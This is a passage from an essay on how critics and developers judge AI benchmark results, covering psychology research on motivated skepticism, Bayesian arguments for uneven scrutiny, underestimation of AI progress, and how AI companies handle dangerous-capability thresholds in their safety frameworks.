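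The study's own results support a better objection. Judges took ELIZA, a scripted chatbot, for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, 21% of the time. If a simple script does as well as GPT-4o, the score must depend heavily on something other than intelligence, and the effect of the persona suggests that much of it is conversational style. Unlike Block's imaginary machine, these results are evidence of how easily an incapable system can do well under these conditions.

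Someone who objected to a test before it was passed, as Charles Ortiz did in the Winograd case, isn't moving the goalposts, but others who repeat the objection later may be. Philosophers and scientists have raised so many objections that when a test is passed, a critic can usually find an old one that applies. Someone who treated the Turing test as decisive until 2024 and began citing Block in 2025 has changed the standard after the test was passed. They may have a good reason, such as being persuaded by an argument they had overlooked, but they should say that they changed their mind.

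## Evidence about the judges' own bias

Anyone who accuses a critic of moving the goalposts is claiming that the critic examined a machine's pass more harshly than a failure because the pass was unwelcome. Psychologists call this motivated skepticism and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with questions unrelated to AI.

### The same study with a different result

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment in 1979. They chose 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read two invented studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method produced which finding, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results.

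The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8:

| Students | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |

The students first saw only a study's result, and later its details and some criticisms. After seeing only the result that the death penalty doesn't deter, its supporters reported moving 0.7 points against it. After reading the details and criticisms of the same study, they reported having moved 0.7 points in favour. Opponents did the reverse with the study that found deterrence. The criticisms seem to have given both groups a reason to ignore a result that had at first persuaded them a little. Similar criticisms are easy to find for benchmarks, since almost all of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed had some weakness.

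By the end, both groups reported more extreme opinions than they had started with. This second finding, called polarization, has held up less well than the biased ratings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found substantial bias in how people judged essays and polarization when people reported how their own attitudes had changed. Studies that measured attitudes before and after the reading mostly did not find polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization is real but infrequent.

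When political scientists repeated the experiment online in 2014, they found almost the same bias in the ratings. But they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, and both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they got. People can therefore rate an unwelcome study poorly and still learn from it. A critic who complains about a test after a machine passes it may likewise have become somewhat more confident in the machine.

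### Bad news and well-informed readers

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. Participants were told they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some were told that an unchanged strip meant good health, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People who got the bad news waited longer before accepting it, were more likely to repeat the test, and thought the test less accurate.

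A critic can do the same with a benchmark by accepting a machine's failure at once but checking a pass until something turns up.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) asked two groups of students, of 126 and 136 people, to rate the strength of four arguments on each side of debates about gun control and affirmative action. Although the researchers had told them several times to be objective, students with strong opinions or good political knowledge usually rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Those with weak opinions or little knowledge showed little or no bias.

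The students also spent a second or two longer on opposing arguments. For the best informed and those with the strongest opinions, the difference was four to seven seconds. When Taber and Lodge asked the second group to list their thoughts, they listed far more about opposing arguments, and nearly all of these were hostile. In another task, the students chose which arguments to read after seeing only which organisation had made each one. Well-informed students chose their own side 70–75% of the time, though they were supposed to be preparing to explain the issue to others.

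This result is worrying for AI because experts are the best at finding real faults in a benchmark, and many of them have published opinions about what machines can do. But Taber and Lodge measured knowledge with a quiz on American politics, so their study is only indirect evidence about computer scientists.

In the second of his 1993 experiments, Jonathan Koehler tested scientists from both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception (ESP). *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) explains that he recruited them through a mailing list he compiled from parapsychological and sceptical organisations. The scientists judged a report of an ESP study, and rated its quality higher when its result agreed with their own view. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as the quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. This is a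 good reason to ask critics of AI tests to name a specific fault.

In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict what a study would find before they read about it. People rated the study's method more highly when the result matched their prediction. They had no obvious stake in the result, which suggests that merely expecting a result can affect how people judge the research behind it.

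### When extra suspicion is rational

Expecting a result is different from wanting it, and expecting one result can justify some suspicion of another. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people have Ditto and Lopez's enzyme deficiency, and that a real test is right 90% of the time. It will give a bad result to 45 of the people who have the deficiency and 95 of those who don't. About two thirds of the bad results will be wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the good ones, so it is reasonable to repeat the test only after a bad result.

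The same is true of a surprising pass by a machine. Take the pass rates from the earlier Bayesian example, and suppose that one test in five has the shortcut. After a pass, someone who had given the system a 1% chance of having the ability should put the chance that the test has the shortcut at 72%, compared with 28% for someone who started at 50%. The sceptic therefore has more reason to look for a fault, even without wanting to find one.

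In parapsychology, surprising results have cast doubt on the methods that produced them. Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) observes that parapsychologists find experimental evidence for psychic powers about as easily as other scientists find evidence for ordinary effects. If psychic powers don't exist, these successes show how often standard methods detect things that aren't there. Other scientists use the same methods, so the same doubt applies to results we like.

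Lord, Ross and Lepper thought their students could reasonably rate a study lower for contradicting their opinion if they had good grounds for that opinion. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), objects that this makes people's conclusions depend on the order in which they saw the evidence. Two people who read the same two conflicting studies in opposite orders would end up disagreeing if each believed the one they read first and discounted the other.

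The Bayesian calculation avoids this problem if the judge also reconsiders the older evidence. Someone may doubt that machines can reason because machines failed ten earlier tests. If a machine then unexpectedly passes a new test, that person should suspect the old tests as well as the new one, since the old tests may have had confusing instructions or a broken grader. Checking only the new test favors the earlier results just because they came first.

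The rational defence also covers only judging evidence by what one expects, not by what one would like to be true. In most of these experiments, people expected the answer they wanted, so it's hard to say whether expectation or desire influenced them. One experiment tried to separate the two with scientific hypotheses that people found morally offensive. People judged offensive hypotheses to be worse explanations even after the researchers accounted for how likely each person had thought the hypothesis was. Paying them to be accurate did not remove the bias.

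### Allowing for an uneven search

Kelly illustrates good and bad suspicion with Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues. Socrates gives Cebes an argument that people have immortal souls, but Cebes is sure that they don't. If he rejects the argument just because he dislikes its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But his disbelief may instead make him study the argument so carefully that he finds a word used in two senses. That mistake would be just as good a reason to reject the argument if a believer had found it. Similarly, whether a particular hidden test in SWE-Bench Pro was broken doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had a selfish motive for auditing the benchmark.

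Someone who searches harder for faults on one side of a question will probably find more there. Kelly argues that people who know they have done this should become less confident in the beliefs that benefited from the uneven search. Suppose that a test a machine passed and a test it failed each have five faults. A critic spends a week on the passed test and has an 80% chance of finding each fault, but spends only an afternoon on the failed test and has a 20% chance of finding each. On average, the critic will find four faults in the passed test and one in the failed test, so the passed test will look four times as bad even though the two are equally flawed.

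Critics could help readers by reporting how long they spent on each test. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) attributes to Kelly the view that selective scrutiny is rational. Kelly does think it can be sensible to spend more time on surprising evidence, much as scientists concentrate on results their theories can't explain. But he treats how to spend one's time as a separate question from how confident to be afterwards. He excuses people who have never heard of the bias, but that excuse doesn't cover anyone who has read about these experiments.

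### Have experts underrated AI?

Samuel Bowman, who helped create the SNLI and GLUE benchmarks, thinks researchers often understate what current systems can do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman 2021) gives the example of a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who found a way to alter a reading-comprehension test so that it fooled machines but not people. The best model they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model fell only from 89 to 69, so its error rate on the altered test was about half as high. Researchers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

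Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT. On one version of the Winograd test, BERT did slightly worse than chance while the newer DeBERTa got 96%. A reader of those papers might think that the latest models had BERT's weaknesses as well as their own strengths.

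Researchers also overstate theoretical arguments. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between words and the world outside language. But the argument doesn't predict how well such a system will translate or answer questions, and Bowman found papers that cited it as if it did.

Such claims mislead readers whether or not anyone meant to make the machines look bad. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers have good reason to choose older models whose behaviour others have already documented. Bowman also warns that hype is real, citing a 2018 paper that greatly exaggerated how close machine translation had come to human quality.

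Forecasts are a broader check on bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

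The errors were not independent, so they are weaker evidence of bias than they appear. Ten unbiased forecasts that depended on ten unrelated things would all be too low only about once in 1,000 times (1/2¹⁰), but if they all depended on whether AI progress would speed up, one surprise could make every one of them too low. Todd says a large part of his own mistake was not knowing whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

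Some forecasters were too optimistic instead. Todd's own prediction for AI companies' revenue may turn out to be too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable parts of their scenario of very rapid progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. According to Todd, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, though they had the clearest financial reason to exaggerate.

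Bowman's and Todd's findings are a good reason to ask a critic which model a result came from and how old it is. But they can't show why a particular critic rejected a particular pass. A critic who expected slow progress may have found a real shortcut that someone expecting fast progress missed.

### When the developer wants the test to be wrong

A developer usually wants its model to pass a test, but not if the test is for a dangerous ability. Passing may force the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, and the developer could avoid this by calling the test invalid or raising the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that set such thresholds. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) objects that each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models, grades its own compliance and can revise the rules when it likes.

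Anthropic faced this choice in February 2026. One of its thresholds was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic stated in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer rule it out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

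Anthropic had a fair reason for setting the tests aside. They were designed to rule the ability out, so they were easier than the job itself. A model that failed them was clearly below the threshold, but one that passed could be on either side of it. The survey is harder to defend as a substitute, because outsiders can't repeat it and the respondents were Anthropic employees judging their own company's model. This is a concrete example of the AI Downside's complaint.

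In November 2026 Anthropic did the opposite with a different threshold, that of AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic can hardly have been moving the goalposts to avoid the threshold, since it declared the threshold met before attributing the ability to any model. Its motives are still unclear, because a company selling shares has reasons both to disclose risks and to advertise fast progress.

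Suspicious timing alone doesn't show that a company revised a test out of bias. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains this threshold. The timing invites suspicion, but OpenAI cited the growing risks as its reason and announced more monitoring, which added about 20% in computing overhead. Rewriting the framework also doesn't necessarily mean raising the threshold.

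Critics have a stronger complaint about a clause OpenAI added in April 2025, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The AI Downside describes this as lowering the bar if a rival ships first. But the clause keeps the same definition of a pass and changes what the company has to do after one, which may matter more to everyone else.

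When the best models all pass a test of a dangerous capability, the test can no longer rank them, but a pass is still evidence of that capability. People can also misread such a test as uninformative. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, whose security company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. His team came to regard those benchmarks as "useless".

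Doubts about a test should also count for less when the ability is dangerous. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm, and adequate safeguards would prevent that harm at a loss of 5 units. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. In the earlier Bayesian example, the judge still gave the system a 14% chance of having the ability after someone discovered the shortcut. That chance is too low to justify announcing that a machine can reason, but high enough to justify the safeguards. A developer that discredits a test for a dangerous ability should therefore keep its precautions until a better test shows that the model lacks the ability.

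### What reduces the bias

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to help much, since Taber and Lodge did so repeatedly and still found bias. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair as possible. A critic of a benchmark can similarly ask whether they would accept the same fault as an excuse if the machine had failed.

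Public bets also help, if someone neutral judges them. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex essay, bet a reader $100 that image generators would soon be able to follow complicated descriptions. They agreed on five scenes, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could draw at least three of them correctly, with ten attempts at each. Three months later he announced that he had won. Readers disagreed, and staff at a data-labelling company checked the pictures and decided against him. In 2025 a newer OpenAI model drew the scenes correctly. Because the terms were fixed, an enthusiast's early claim didn't count as a pass. But a bet settles only what its terms cover, so this one didn't settle whether the model understood the descriptions.

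Making predictions before a test has worked well in psychology. Some journals now review a study's design and agree to publish it before anyone knows the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of such studies in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary studies. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas, but the gap is very large. In a small example from AI, Taylor Webb predicted that people would struggle with analogies in a shuffled alphabet, and he turned out to be wrong.

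Predictions published in advance still have to be graded, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own. They found that progress was between 58% and 84% of the predicted pace, depending on how they combined the individual scores. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* has a similar weakness. In February 2026 the company set a goal, due by January 2027, of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty. It announced in October that it had succeeded. Anyone can compare the result with the goal's original wording, but Anthropic decided that it had met the goal.

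Blind audits deal with the bias more directly, because a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can't judge a study by it. In 1977, Michael Mahoney sent journal reviewers papers with identical methods but different results, and they rated the methods higher when the results suited their own theories. In AI, Aggarwal and Hu came close to a blind audit when they had models judge coding tasks without showing them which systems had passed. There are few other recorded examples, and blinding will be difficult when a pass is widely reported, but an auditor can still hide from reviewers which individual questions the machine got right.

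Joint studies by opponents can produce results that neither side can easily dismiss. In *The Transparent Psi Project*, 12 believers in psychic powers and 13 sceptics reviewed the design of an experiment before it began. The experiment repeated a 2011 study by Daryl Bem, in which people guessed the position of a hidden picture and were right about 53% of the time. In the new study, more than 2,000 participants were right 49.9% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

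Opponents are in a better position to settle a dispute when they can run an experiment than when they can only discuss it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI catastrophe and 11 who weren't, and had them argue for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%. In the dispute about GPT-4 and analogies, by contrast, Webb and colleagues could have agreed with Lewis and Mitchell on a version of the puzzles that needs no counting, and each side could have written down its prediction of GPT-4's score before anyone ran the test.
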